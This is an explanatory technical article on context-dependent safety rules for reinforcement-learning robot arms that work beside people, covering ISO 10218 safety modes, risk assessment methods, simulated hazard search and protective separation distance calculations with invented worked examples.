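# Context-dependent safety rules for learned robot controllers that work beside people

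## Robots beside people, learned controllers, and rules that depend on the situation

In human-robot collaboration, a person and a robot share a space, and often a task, at the same time. Industrial robots traditionally stood behind fences, which provided most of the protection by keeping people out while the arm moved. A robot without a fence needs other rules, many of which apply only in certain situations. For example, the arm should slow down when someone comes near, may touch a person while handing over a part, and must never swing a knife past anyone. Such rules are harder to design when a learned controller, usually a neural network trained by trial and error, moves the arm, because no engineer has written down where the arm will go.

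EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, counts an application as collaborative if the robot and operator are inside the same safeguarded space for at least part of the robot's sequence. Such work ranges from a worker passing a delivery robot in a corridor to a person and a robot lifting a heavy object together. In a 2024 European survey, 10% of respondents in industry reported using collaborative robots at work. According to the International Federation of Robotics, the robot makers' trade body, most of these robots work alongside people without collaborating closely, either doing a separate job or taking turns. Handing over an object is one of the more demanding forms of collaboration. EU-OSHA notes that people and robots get in each other's way most often when both reach for the same thing.

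### The same movement in two situations

The example cell is an invented workplace where an arm and a worker share a bench, and the arm fetches things for the worker at up to 1.0 m/s. If the arm carries a metal part across the bench at that speed with nobody in the room, the worst outcome is a damaged part, gripper or bench. But if the worker's hand is on the bench 30 cm ahead of the gripper, the arm, moving on the same path with the same speed and load, would reach the hand in 0.3 s. A person needs about that long to notice something and begin to move.

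Whether an action is safe depends on the robot's surroundings as well as the robot. A project page at Carnegie Mellon University gives the same example of an arm moving fast in free space or near a human hand, and adds the example of pouring water into a cup or near a keyboard or power outlet.

A single minimum distance between the gripper and any person cannot both allow a handover and protect a colleague who walks past with her back to the bench. A handover ends with the gripper and the worker's hand on the same object, so the minimum has to be zero, which gives the colleague no protection. A minimum of half a metre protects her but prevents the worker from getting the part, and any smaller distance above zero would still block the handover.

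A fixed speed limit works better than a fixed distance. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the current robot safety standard requires a reduced-speed function with a ceiling of 250 mm/s, and a designer could run the arm at that speed all the time. A 1.5 m trip would then take 6 s instead of 1.5 s, and the arm's kinetic energy would fall to a sixteenth, because it is proportional to the square of the speed. This may well be the right answer for light, blunt parts in a plant that can spare the time, and it needs very little software. But the arm in the example cell also fetches a utility knife, and a blade moving at 250 mm/s still cuts. OSHA, the US workplace regulator, similarly notes in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* that robots that carry as little as 3 kg look harmless, yet employers can put them to very dangerous uses.

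### Four safety modes

Safety engineers already have a few safety modes, which are named ways of operating, each with its own limits. EU-OSHA describes four of them.

In a monitored stop (which the agency calls a monitored standstill), the robot halts when a person enters the shared space. Its power stays on, and the control system checks that it does not move. The person can then work directly on the robot, for instance to fit a workpiece, and the robot resumes once the person has left.

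During hand guiding, the operator and the robot can both move, but only the operator decides where. The operator steers the arm with a device that includes an emergency stop. The arm stays within speed and position limits and stops as soon as the operator lets go.

Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot move by itself as long as it stays far enough from a person to stop before the person can reach it. The required distance depends on how fast both are moving, how quickly the controls and brakes respond, and how accurately the sensors measure. A slower robot may come closer. If the gap becomes too small, the robot stops, and it resumes when the person moves away. Safety-rated laser scanners, depth cameras or radar supply the measurements.

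Power and force limiting allows contact between robots and people but keeps the force and pressure below set limits. Because the robot usually stops only after contact, EU-OSHA restricts this mode to specially designed robots with soft surfaces, cushioning and no sharp edges.

ISO 10218:2025 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including its gripper, workpieces, program and surrounding equipment (ISO, 2025). The new edition includes most of ISO/TS 15066, the specification for collaborative robots that ISO issued as a supplement to the older edition (ISO, 2016). ISO still lists that specification as current, though due for revision. IBF Solutions lists three types of collaboration in the new edition: hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. This count differs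 slightly from the one above because the monitored stop now appears in Part 2 among the general safety functions, where it is still available to designers.

Neither part uses the term "collaborative robot". ISO considers only applications collaborative, because the same arm may be acceptable with one tool and task and unacceptable with another. The example cell fits this view fairly well, since no single mode covers its working day. Speed and separation monitoring would not allow the handover, and power and force limiting would not allow the knife. A monitored stop would halt production whenever a colleague walked by, and hand guiding would leave the learned controller unused. The cell therefore has to change modes as the situation changes, and a change at the wrong moment is dangerous. For this reason, EU-OSHA treats the switch between autonomous and collaborative operation as a safety-critical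 function.

### How a controller learns

Reinforcement learning produces a controller without anyone programming its movements. The software works in short time steps, say fifty a second. At each step it receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, and selects an *action*. The situation then changes, partly because of the action, and the software receives a new state and a number called the *reward*, which measures how well things are going by a formula the designer chose.

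In the example cell, whose numbers are all invented, the state might hold the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, the position of the part, and the position of the worker's hand. An action would be a set of joint speeds for the next fiftieth of a second. The reward might be +10 when the part reaches the worker and −0.02 for every step, which adds up to −1 per second.

A *policy*, written π, is the function that turns states into actions: π(a | s) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*. In a robot it is usually a neural network, and "policy" and "learned controller" mean the same thing. The standard mathematical frame is the *Markov decision process*, which has five ingredients:

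- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action *a* in state *s*;
- the reward for each step;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" refers to an assumption about the probabilities: what happens next depends on the present state and action, and the earlier history adds nothing. Training adjusts the network's weights so as to raise the expected total

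J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. In one common family of methods the software makes many attempts, compares how they turned out, and shifts the weights so that the actions which led to better totals become more likely.

The total reward contains only what the designer put into it. Suppose the direct route to the worker takes 1.5 s and passes a few centimetres from her other hand, while a detour takes 2.3 s. Leaving the discount aside, the direct route earns 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 and the detour 7.7. Training will favour the direct route because the total doesn't account for how close it passes to her hand. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) wrote in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that most methods of the time maximised reward without considering safety constraints. One exception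 that already existed was the constrained Markov decision process, which gives the learner a separate cost for unsafe behaviour and a limit on the total cost.

The policy's behaviour also depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the designer leaves out whether a handover is in progress, a worker reaching for the part and a passer-by whose arm happens to be in the same place produce the same state. The policy then cannot learn to treat them differently, however long it trains.

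A robot that learns by trial and error, without a model of its surroundings, cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one, as Gu and colleagues point out. This is unacceptable next to a person, so designers do much of the training in simulation, where a simulated arm can strike a simulated hand without hurting anyone, and then transfer the policy to the real machine. Simulated friction, delays and sensor noise never exactly match the real ones, and Gu and colleagues call such discrepancies inevitable. Simulated people are probably the weakest part of the simulation, since they move only as somebody scripted or modelled them. One project that Gu and colleagues reviewed had trained a controller to pack boxes together with a person, but its developers had not tried it in the real world with people outside the training set.

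### Why one inspection is not enough

An integrator (the firm that builds the robot cell) can approve a conventional robot after running its program, watching the path, and measuring how close the arm comes to the places where people stand. This works because the path repeats. But OSHA describes the movement as predictable provided that the workpiece and the environment stay constant. Even conventional robots can surprise workers, because complex programs contain rare movements.

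With a learned controller, the condition no longer holds. The robot's path depends on what the sensors report at each step, and responding to changes is the reason for using such a controller. Even a deterministic policy with frozen weights, which always gives the same action for the same state, can take a path nobody has seen, because the exact state has never occurred before.

Checking every state in advance is impractical. Six joint angles, six joint speeds and three coordinates for one hand make fifteen numbers, and dividing each into just ten levels gives 10¹⁵ combinations. A computer that tested a million of them per second would need about 32 years, even without accounting for a second person or a knife. Any retraining would change the function, so the old results might no longer hold.

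For power and force limiting, EU-OSHA wants the robot's movements to be logical and predictable for the operator, because people avoid contact that they can see coming. A worker can get used to an arm that always comes from the left, but not to one that picks a new route for each delivery, even if each route is acceptable on its own.

An assessor can approve a limit on the robot's movement that is enforced by something other than the learned controller. Robot cells already work this way to some extent. The control system stores a maximum speed, either fixed or varying with the distance to the operator, and monitors it continually. This monitoring works the same whether a program or a neural network chose the motion. But distance alone cannot determine what the limit should be. A gripper may be 10 cm from a hand during a handover, but it should not be that close to the hand of someone walking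 past. The monitor therefore needs a way to distinguish the two situations.

### Context, hazard, region and rule

*Context* means the facts about people, task, tools and surroundings that determine which safety rules apply at a given moment. Software represents a fact with a *context variable*, such as "handover in progress", which is either true or false. The variable may not match the fact. For example, if it stays true for two seconds after the worker has walked away, the robot applies the wrong limits during that time.

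A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as a moving arm, a blade, or a gap between gripper and bench that can trap a finger. *Risk* combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. Applications of the same kind can differ widely in risk. For example, a small hot metal bolt is more dangerous for a robot to handle than a large box of paper tissues (ISO, 2025).

The *hazardous region* is the set of positions, or of positions and speeds, that a safety rule forbids or restricts in a given context. If *x* is the gripper's position, *v* its speed and *c* the context, the region H(c) is a set of pairs (x, v) that changes with *c*. For example, a gripper 10 cm from a palm and moving at 0.1 m/s can be outside H(handover) but inside H(person passing).

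A *safety rule* specifies a condition (the context), a limit that holds while the condition is true, and when the limit is lifted. People tend to forget the last part, which can depend on why the robot stopped. After an ordinary monitored stop, the robot may continue as soon as the person has left the space. After a stop caused by a fault in a safety function, EU-OSHA requires the operator to restart the robot deliberately from outside the shared space.

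### The contexts of the example cell

In the invented cell, the arm is fixed at a bench, with a worker on the other side and a walkway along one end. A learned controller moves the arm at up to 1.0 m/s. The arm fetches parts and a utility knife from a rack and hands them to the worker. The cell is in a factory, so the person on the walkway is a colleague. ISO wrote the standard for workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and where the operators are working adults, so it would not cover the same arm in a hospital ward or a kitchen.

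Three situations matter, and each of them can occur with or without the knife in the gripper.

| Context | What the arm has to do | A plausible starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody near, part in gripper | Carry the part quickly | Full speed, up to 1.0 m/s |
| Person passing, part in gripper | Keep working if there is room, otherwise slow down or stop | Speed and separation monitoring |
| Handover of a part | Bring the part to the worker's hand and let go | Power and force limiting |
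| Nobody near, knife in gripper | Carry the knife without dropping or throwing it | A lower speed, and a wider meaning of "near" |
| Person passing, knife in gripper | Keep the blade well away from the person | Speed and separation monitoring with extra distance, or a stop |
| Handover of the knife | Hold the knife still, handle towards the worker | Monitored stop while the worker takes it |

Even in the row with the knife and nobody near, the gripper can fail and drop the knife. A knife dropped from 1 m above the floor while moving horizontally at 1.0 m/s falls for about 0.45 s and lands about 45 cm further on, not counting any bounce or slide. The area that counts as "near" therefore has to extend beyond the arm's reach.

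The contexts can also overlap. If a colleague comes down the walkway while the worker has a hand on the part, "handover" and "person passing" are both true, so the rules permit contact with the worker but forbid it with the colleague.

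## Finding the hazards and the situations in which they arise

The six contexts of the example cell came from a few minutes' thought about where people might be standing. A safety rule can only cover a situation that somebody has foreseen, so an integrator needs a more thorough way to find hazardous situations. The usual method is the risk assessment in ISO 12100, the general safety standard for machinery. Part 2 of ISO 10218 requires this assessment for every robot system, as Huck (2024) notes in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe.

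### The steps of a risk assessment

The assessor first sets the limits of the machine, which cover its purpose, users, surroundings and foreseeable misuse. In the example cell, the arm handles small parts and one type of utility knife. The worker is trained, but the colleague on the walkway is not. One foreseeable misuse is that the worker gets impatient and reaches past the arm to take a part from the rack herself. If a learned controller moves the arm, the limits should probably include the exact version of the policy.

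The assessor next identifies the hazards for each task and operating mode. Huck separates a hazard from a *hazardous situation*, in which the hazard endangers somebody, as when a person comes close to a fast-moving arm that does not slow down in time. The assessor therefore looks for pairs of a source of harm and a context in which it can reach someone. The standards supply checklists of common hazards and otherwise rely mostly on brainstorming and experience. For a collaborative robot, the assessor must also consider which part of the body the arm would hit, how hard, and whether people could bypass the safeguards.

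The third step is to estimate the risk. *Toward Reinforcement Learning for Selection and Parameterization of Appropriate Prevention Measures* (Novak, Weistroffer and colleagues, 2026) lists four factors that integrators rate for each hazard: how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether the person could avoid it. A *risk matrix*, a table agreed in advance, converts these ratings into a risk level.

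In the last step, the assessor decides which risks need action. High risks require a change in the design, moderate ones require technical protection such as a light curtain, and low ones require instructions or protective equipment. Every measure changes the machine, so the integrator then repeats the steps. For example, a new fence that keeps the colleague away from the arm might leave a gap where the arm can trap the worker's hand.

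### From tasks to a list of contexts

An assessor can produce candidate contexts almost mechanically by listing the possible values of each fact and combining them. The example cell has three phases of work (fetching, carrying, handing over), three loads (nothing, a part, the knife), and four arrangements of people (nobody near, the worker's hands on the bench, a colleague on the walkway, or both). It also has three operating modes (automatic running, teaching the arm a new position, and clearing a fault). That makes 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 combinations.

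The assessor can soon eliminate most of these combinations. Some are impossible, such as carrying a part with an empty gripper, and many of the rest can be merged because they need the same limits. But a combination that is possible has to stay on the list even if it should not happen. For example, the software reaches a state where a handover is in progress with nobody at the bench if the worker walks away while "handover in progress" is still true.

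The table shows six of the contexts that remain. The ratings are invented and are for a cell that has no protection yet, so the arm moves at up to 1.0 m/s whoever is near. Severity (S) runs from 1 for a bruise to 4 for death. Exposure (E), probability (P) and difficulty of avoiding the harm (A) run from 1 to 3, where 3 is worst. The score is S × (E + P + A).

| Context | What could happen | S | E | P | A | Score |
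|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a part, worker's hand on the bench | The gripper crushes the hand against the bench | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 24 |
| Carrying the knife, colleague passing | The blade hits her neck | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 24 |
| Handing over the knife | The arm moves as the worker reaches for the handle, and the blade cuts her hand | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| Clearing a fault, technician within the arm's reach | The arm restarts and pins the technician against the rack | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
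| Handing over a part | The gripper pinches a finger | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Handing over a part, colleague leaning over the bench | The arm bumps into the colleague, who does not expect contact | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |

The ranking of the hazards depends on the formula. If the assessor multiplies all four ratings, the knife passing the colleague falls from joint first place to a tie with the pinched finger, at 24 points each. Novak and colleagues point out that risk matrices are not standardised, so two organisations can rate the same hazard differently. It seems wise to treat any hazard that could kill someone as high risk, whatever its score.

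The probability rating is the least reliable of the four. Huck notes that industry has little experience with the hazards of collaborative robots compared with other machinery. A newly trained policy has no accident records, so the assessor is more or less guessing.

### Guide words, fault trees and control loops

Several methods make the search for hazards more systematic than brainstorming. In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, analysts apply a fixed set of guide words to each step of a process. In the example cell, one step is "the gripper opens once the worker has hold of the part". With the guide word "no", the gripper never opens and the worker pulls against a rigid arm. With "early", the part falls on her foot. With "reverse", the gripper closes on her finger, and with "other than", it opens for the colleague's hand.

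The original guide words, such as "high pressure", do not suit robots. Huck describes an adaptation by Martin-Guillerez and colleagues called HAZOP-UML, which replaces the chemical flow diagram with diagrams from software design. Guiochet and colleagues applied it to a robot that helps people walk. The method is good at finding deviations from steps in the diagrams. It is weaker at finding two deviations that occur together, and it does not cover steps missing from the diagrams.

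A *fault tree* starts at the other end. The analyst picks an unwanted event, such as "the arm moves while the worker's hand is on the knife", and works backwards through everything that could cause it. "Or" joins causes that are each sufficient, and "and" joins causes that must occur together. The tree also lets the analyst calculate. Suppose that the camera misses the worker's hand in 1 of 1,000 knife handovers, that a force sensor misses her grip in 1 of 100, and that the arm moves only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the event occurs in 1 of 100,000 handovers. But if both sensors depend on a computer that freezes in 1 of 10,000 handovers, the total rises to about 11 in 100,000, nearly all of it because of the computer. (These numbers are invented too.)

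Fault trees are therefore useful for showing when a backup adds little protection. But the analyst has to know the unwanted event beforehand. The tree also traces mainly failures, so it can miss the many accidents in which every component works as specified.

Nancy Leveson developed *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) for those accidents. The analyst draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers, some of which may be people, each giving commands and receiving feedback. Then the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe. STPA has four categories for this, and in the example cell they give the following results for the command "apply the handover limits":

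- **The controller does not give the command, or the robot does not follow it.** The arm stops short, and the worker leans into its path to grab the part.
- **The controller gives it when it should not.** The camera takes the colleague's arm for the worker's, and the robot may now touch the colleague.
- **It comes too early or too late.** The limits that permit contact apply before the arm has slowed down.
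- **It ends too soon or lasts too long.** The variable stays true for two seconds after the worker has left.

These are all mismatches between the context and the software's record of it, and they can occur even when no part is broken. That makes STPA probably the best fit of the three for context-dependent rules. Huck cites a case study in which Adriaensen and colleagues applied it to a mobile robot that works with people. STPA does not supply quantities, however. An analyst can use it to discover that the variable may stay true for too long, but needs a separate calculation to find that the arm can travel 2 m in those two seconds.

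All three methods rely on people to do the analysis, and few integrators of collaborative robots seem to use the newer ones. Huck reports interviews with 16 experts from the German automation industry and an online questionnaire with 28 other participants. Most used office software such as spreadsheets, and about half used commercial risk-assessment programs, which mainly guide the user through the procedure and produce documentation. None said they used STPA, HAZOP-UML or any of the other research methods Huck reviewed. Almost all considered experience the most important factor, but experience with robots that run fixed programs is of limited help when a neural network chooses the path. Huck acknowledges that the sample is small.

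### Searching for behaviour that leads to injury

Huck proposes using a computer to search for hazardous situations. He simulates a robot cell and a worker in the same scene and searches for worker actions that make the cell respond unsafely.

His simplest illustration is a robot on a grid, with a monitored strip around it. When the worker enters the strip, the robot begins to stop, which takes as long as two of her steps. If she walks straight at the robot, she takes two steps through the strip, and the robot has stopped by the time she reaches it. If she comes from the side, she takes only one step through the strip and reaches the robot while it is still moving. This flaw is easy to spot on a small grid but much harder to spot in a real cell, where the stopping time depends on the arm's speed and posture.

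The search needs a simulation model, its starting state, the set of states it can be in, a set *B* of possible worker behaviours, and a specification that classifies every state as safe or unsafe. It looks for a behaviour in *B* that leads to an unsafe state. In Huck's first experiments, the worker could combine any of 6 walking steps with any of 6 upper-body movements, which gave 36 actions. A behaviour was a sequence of up to eight actions, so there were 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, full-length sequences. A state was unsafe if the arm hit the worker with more force than the published limit for that part of the body.

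Most sequences are harmless, and a plain "safe" or "unsafe" gives the search little to go on. Huck therefore scores how close each moment came to an injury. One version of the score *r* uses the robot's speed *v*, its distance *d* from the nearest part of the body, the contact force *F* and the permitted force F_max:

- r = 0 if *v* is no higher than a chosen threshold;
- r = e^(−d) if the robot is faster than that but not touching her;
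- r = F/F_max + 1 if it is faster than that and touching her.

With *d* in metres, a near miss at 10 cm scores 0.90 and a distance of 1 m scores 0.37. A contact at half the permitted force scores 1.5, and the added 1 ensures that every such contact outranks every near miss. The highest score during a run becomes the score of the whole sequence. The score works for blunt collisions but not for the example cell's knife. At the 0.25 m/s threshold Huck uses to plot the score, a blade passing someone's face at 0.2 m/s would score zero. The score also leaves out how likely the worker is to behave this way, because data to estimate this are hard to get. An assessor still has to judge whether the behaviour is foreseeable.

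The search algorithm was *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible action sequences. It focuses on branches that have scored well, occasionally tries neglected ones, and completes each sequence with random actions. Huck compared it with a baseline that picked every action at random. He built six scenarios, each with a deliberate safety flaw, and ran both methods ten times per scenario, with at most 320 sequences per run. Random search missed the hazard in 7 of 60 runs and tree search in 1 of 60. With so few misses, part of the difference may be due to luck, but tree search was also faster in all six scenarios. In a cell with two adjacent robots, for example, it took an average of 69 sequences to find the first unsafe state, compared with 174 for random search.

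In the one case where the search missed the hazard, a pressure mat protected the open front of a robot cell but not its sides. A worker reaching in from the left could be hit hard, but from the right she could reach only the slow part of the arm near its base, where the force stayed below the limit. The search found the mild collision on the right, kept refining it, and never found the dangerous one on the left.

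A poorly chosen score can distort the search in another way. In a case study with a mobile robot on a factory floor, Huck replaced tree search with reinforcement learning. The simulated worker learned, for example, to wait until the robot was passing and then step into a gap between the detection zones of its laser scanners. But when the reward added up over a run, the worker learned to cause repeated near misses, because a collision would have ended the run and it would have earned no more reward. This behavior almost disappeared when Huck rewarded only the highest score in each run.

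Guided search is not always better than random search. In a simulated gearbox assembly station with no safeguards, random search found more different unsafe sequences. When Huck added a light curtain and progressively shortened its reaction time, unsafe sequences became rarer and guided search began to find more of them than random search did. It would therefore make sense to start with random search on an early design and use guided search once the cell already looks safe.

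This kind of search suits learned controllers fairly well because it requires only the controller's responses, not an understanding of the network. An integrator can also repeat it after each retraining, which takes some computing time. But Huck assumes that the robot responds to the same behaviour in the same way every time. A policy that draws its actions at random does not, so each sequence would need several runs.

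### Collisions that the safety zones allow

In an earlier master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Falsification of Robot Safety Systems using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Andersson and Kara (2021) worked with the robot maker ABB on a more specific problem. They simulated a station with a large industrial robot and two kinds of safety zone. The robot slowed down if a person entered a yellow zone and stopped if a person entered a red one. *Falsification* means trying to prove a claim wrong, in this case the claim that the zones prevent collisions.

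A simulated person started somewhere in the station and learned to move so that the robot would hit them. In the most detailed model, the state contained the person's position, heading and speed, the robot's speed and six joint angles, and whether the person was in a zone. Each action changed the person's heading by up to 20° and changed their walking speed.

The thesis shows that the outcome of training depends heavily on what counts as a collision. In an earlier model of the station, Andersson and Kara tried two reward functions, both of which gave 2,500 points for a valid collision and deducted points for distance from the robot. The first penalised people who walked into the robot, on the assumption that nobody wants to be hit, and the simulated person ended up standing still. The second accepted any collision as long as the robot was moving, and deducted 250 points for bumping into a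 stationary one. This version worked, and when they plotted ten collisions after training, all the valid ones lay in the part of the station that the zones left unprotected.

Once the simulated person could collide with any part of the robot, the counterweight was also found to be a hazard, because it stuck out at the back and could still be moving when someone approached from outside the red zone. Andersson and Kara then added a red zone around the base, much as an integrator would.

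Training was unstable, though. In the comparison of rewards, the learner found its best strategy after 75 minutes and later lost it. Changes to the algorithm made training more stable, but the method still had to be retuned for similar stations. Few people will use it in place of spreadsheets if each new cell needs an expert in reinforcement learning. Huck's tree search, three years later, had fewer settings to adjust, but he tested it only in simulation and on flaws he had planted himself.

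### Storing hazards and choosing safeguards

Storing hazards as general rules lets software apply them to new situations, so each assessment no longer has to start from nothing. Huck describes a system by Awad and colleagues that does this at the design stage. It records the properties of the product, equipment and process, and its rules link these properties to the hazards they usually bring.

In *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, a thesis on service robots, Ertle (2013) went further and had the robot assess risk while it worked. He was particularly concerned with the *object interaction hazard*, in which an object the robot is handling does harm because of another object nearby. He wrote the hazards as "Safety Principles", general enough to remain valid in situations the developers had never seen. The robot's planner anticipated the situations its possible actions would lead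 to, a separate component rated their risk, and the planner took the ratings into account. Ertle demonstrated this *dynamic risk assessment* in simulations and with a real robot.

For the example cell, a principle might be that an exposed edge near a body part can cut, and that the risk rises with speed. If the cell receives a scraper next year, the principle covers it without another meeting, but only if someone has written the principle and the robot knows that the scraper has an exposed edge. Ertle acknowledged that such knowledge may be incomplete and looked at ways to extend it, including learning from human demonstrations. Researchers now also ask vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, to name such hazards.

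Novak and colleagues automate the step after hazard identification, in which the integrator chooses protective measures. Their learner places physical barriers, detection barriers that are active for part of the robot's cycle, and box-shaped zones in which the tool must slow down. It draws each measure point by point, so it sets the size as well as the type. The reward rises as contact becomes less likely and risk falls, and drops when a measure takes floor space from people, lengthens the cycle or needs a larger speed zone. The learner finishes when every risk is acceptable.

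Novak and colleagues trained the learner on only one simulated workstation, in one of its two scenarios, after adjusting the reward weights by hand. It settled on a barrier to the right of the robot, which protects people approaching from that side, and a speed zone. The speed zone remained active for the robot's entire motion, so it was not a context-dependent rule. They report no comparison with an engineer's layout or a conventional optimiser, and leave other workstations to future work.

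More importantly, the learner does not identify unforeseen hazards. Novak and colleagues specify in advance where they expect people to be, and do not count contacts anywhere else. They also consider only collisions and crushing, so a knife's edge would not count as a hazard. If the assessor has overlooked a context, the learner will arrange the barriers using an incomplete list of contexts.

### Can the list be complete?

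Search weakens, but does not remove, the obvious objection to context-dependent rules, which is that no list of contexts is ever complete and the accident will happen in a missing one. When a search finds an unsafe behaviour, the assessor has a recording to replay and a flaw to fix, but the assessor learns much less from a search that finds nothing. Huck's budget of 320 sequences covers roughly one in nine billion of the full-length sequences. His miss rates are also for flaws that he had planted, and nobody knows the rate for flaws that nobody has thought of.

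Exhaustive search is possible if the model is coarse enough. SAFER-HRC, a method by Askarpour and colleagues that Huck describes, represents the worker, the robot and the layout in logic. A solver looks for any behaviour the model allows that breaks a safety constraint. Huck tried a related two-stage approach. A coarse model first lists every sequence of events, up to a fixed length, that could put the worker in the shared space while the robot is running. Only those sequences are then simulated in detail. For one station, the first stage cut 17,441 feasible sequences to 22. For the gearbox station, it cut 366 to 83, and the simulation confirmed 45 of those as unsafe when there was no light curtain.

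But this covers only what is in the model. In the gearbox station without a curtain, the methods that relied on simulation alone found 11 unsafe sequences that the coarse model had missed. In one, the worker reached for a workpiece, accidentally pressed the start button with an elbow, and set the robot moving towards their own head and hands. Huck had deliberately made the coarse model cautious about space, timing and force, but it missed this case because nobody had thought of an elbow as something that presses buttons. The accident could happen in the detailed simulation because the elbow and the button were both physical objects there. By the same reasoning, a sleeve can't catch on the gripper in a simulation that doesn't include sleeves.

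An integrator can, however, limit the effect of a gap in the list. The list should end with a row that applies the strictest limit, normally a stop, to any combination that matches no other row. (Stopping is not always safe, because a motionless arm can keep a hand trapped.) If the software recognises an unforeseen situation as unfamiliar, the result is then some lost production. The remaining danger is an unforeseen situation that the software misclassifies as a familiar one, such as a colleague reaching across the bench while "handover in progress" is true. The limits in each familiar context therefore need some margin in case the software has identified the wrong context.

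## Measuring a hazardous region from speed, distance and contact

A list of contexts shows where people could get hurt, but a monitor can only enforce limits in metres, metres per second or newtons. An integrator calculates these limits differently depending on whether the context allows contact.

### The protective separation distance

For speed and separation monitoring, the integrator needs the *protective separation distance*, S, which is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before a person reaches it. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) follows ISO/TS 15066 and calculates it as

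S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_h + Z_r.

The terms have the following meanings:

- v_h(T_r + T_s) is how far the person travels, at speed v_h, while the safety system reacts (T_r) and the robot brakes (T_s).
- v_r T_r is how far the robot travels, at speed v_r, before its brakes take hold.
- B is the robot's braking distance.
- C is the intrusion allowance, which covers how far a hand or arm can get past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
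- Z_h and Z_r are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The formula predates the 2025 standard but still seems to hold. ISO's table of contents for Part 2 lists Annex L, on separation distance, as normative (binding). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the old and new documents clause by clause and reports that the formulas from ISO/TS 15066 moved into this annex. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj et al., 2026) reports that the new edition also refines the calculation, so an integrator should take the exact wording from the annex.

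If the robot brakes at a constant rate *a*, then T_s = v_r/a and B = v_r²/(2a). Suppose that in the example cell the person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 s, and the arm takes 0.3 s to stop from 1.0 m/s, which is a braking rate of 3.3 m/s². The three allowances total 20 cm. The table gives the result for three speeds.

| Arm's speed | Person's travel | Arm's travel while reacting | Braking distance | Allowances | Required distance |
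|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 64.0 cm | 10.0 cm | 15.0 cm | 20.0 cm | 109.0 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 40.0 cm | 5.0 cm | 3.8 cm | 20.0 cm | 68.8 cm |
| 0.25 m/s | 28.0 cm | 2.5 cm | 0.9 cm | 20.0 cm | 51.4 cm |

The hazardous region therefore depends on the robot's speed. A gripper 80 cm from the colleague is inside H(person passing) at 1.0 m/s and outside it at 0.5 m/s. Cutting the speed to a quarter reduces the braking distance to a sixteenth, but it reduces the total distance only by about half, because most of the total comes from the person's own movement and from the allowances.

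A robot controller usually needs the same relation the other way round, as the highest speed it may use at a measured distance *d*. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give it for constant braking, with all the allowances included in C:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT_r − v_h.

In the example cell, this allows 0.65 m/s at 80 cm and 0.23 m/s at 50 cm. The limit reaches zero at 36 cm, because the person can cover 16 cm in the reaction time and the allowances take up the other 20 cm.

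The formula assumes that v_r stays at the robot's present speed during the reaction time, but a learned controller may accelerate or turn towards the person at the next step. If the arm in the example cell is moving at 0.25 m/s and can accelerate as hard as it brakes, it can reach 0.58 m/s before braking begins, which raises the required distance from 0.51 m to 0.73 m. The integrator can either use the larger distance or have a separate safety function hold the speed at 0.25 m/s.

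### Where the inputs come from

The braking figures should come from the robot itself. Novak and colleagues take them from the manufacturer's charts of stopping times and distances. Constant braking is an approximation, and where it is too rough, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends measuring stops in the actual application. The paper also works through a case where conditions get worse during operation. The reaction takes 60 ms longer, braking weakens to 1.2 m/s², and the uncertainty grows by 10 cm, which raises the required distance from about 1.90 m to 2.86 m. Weaker braking accounts for 70 cm of the increase and the slower reaction for 16 cm. A robot 2.0 m from a person, which had 10 cm to spare before the change, would then be 86 cm too close.

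The person's speed comes from ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the standard sets this speed at 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. The worker at the bench reaches more than she walks, and using 2.0 m/s increases the example cell's distance from 1.09 m to 1.25 m.

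Some researchers assume lower speeds. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. With its reaction and stopping times, this shortens the required distance by 18 cm. The distance has to be long enough even when the person moves faster than assumed, though she may well move that slowly most of the time. An assessor should therefore ask for the reason behind any speed below the standard's.

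The allowances vary even more. The same work on virtual model control allows 8 cm for intrusion when the sensing can detect a hand, and 2 cm for each uncertainty. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, gives much larger figures for cameras and 3D laser scanners that watch a fixed volume. A system that reliably detects objects 55 mm thick detects an arm from the elbow upwards. A hand and forearm could therefore already be inside the volume, so the guide adds 388 mm. If the smallest detectable object is 70 mm thick, the system may miss the whole arm, so the guide adds 850 mm.

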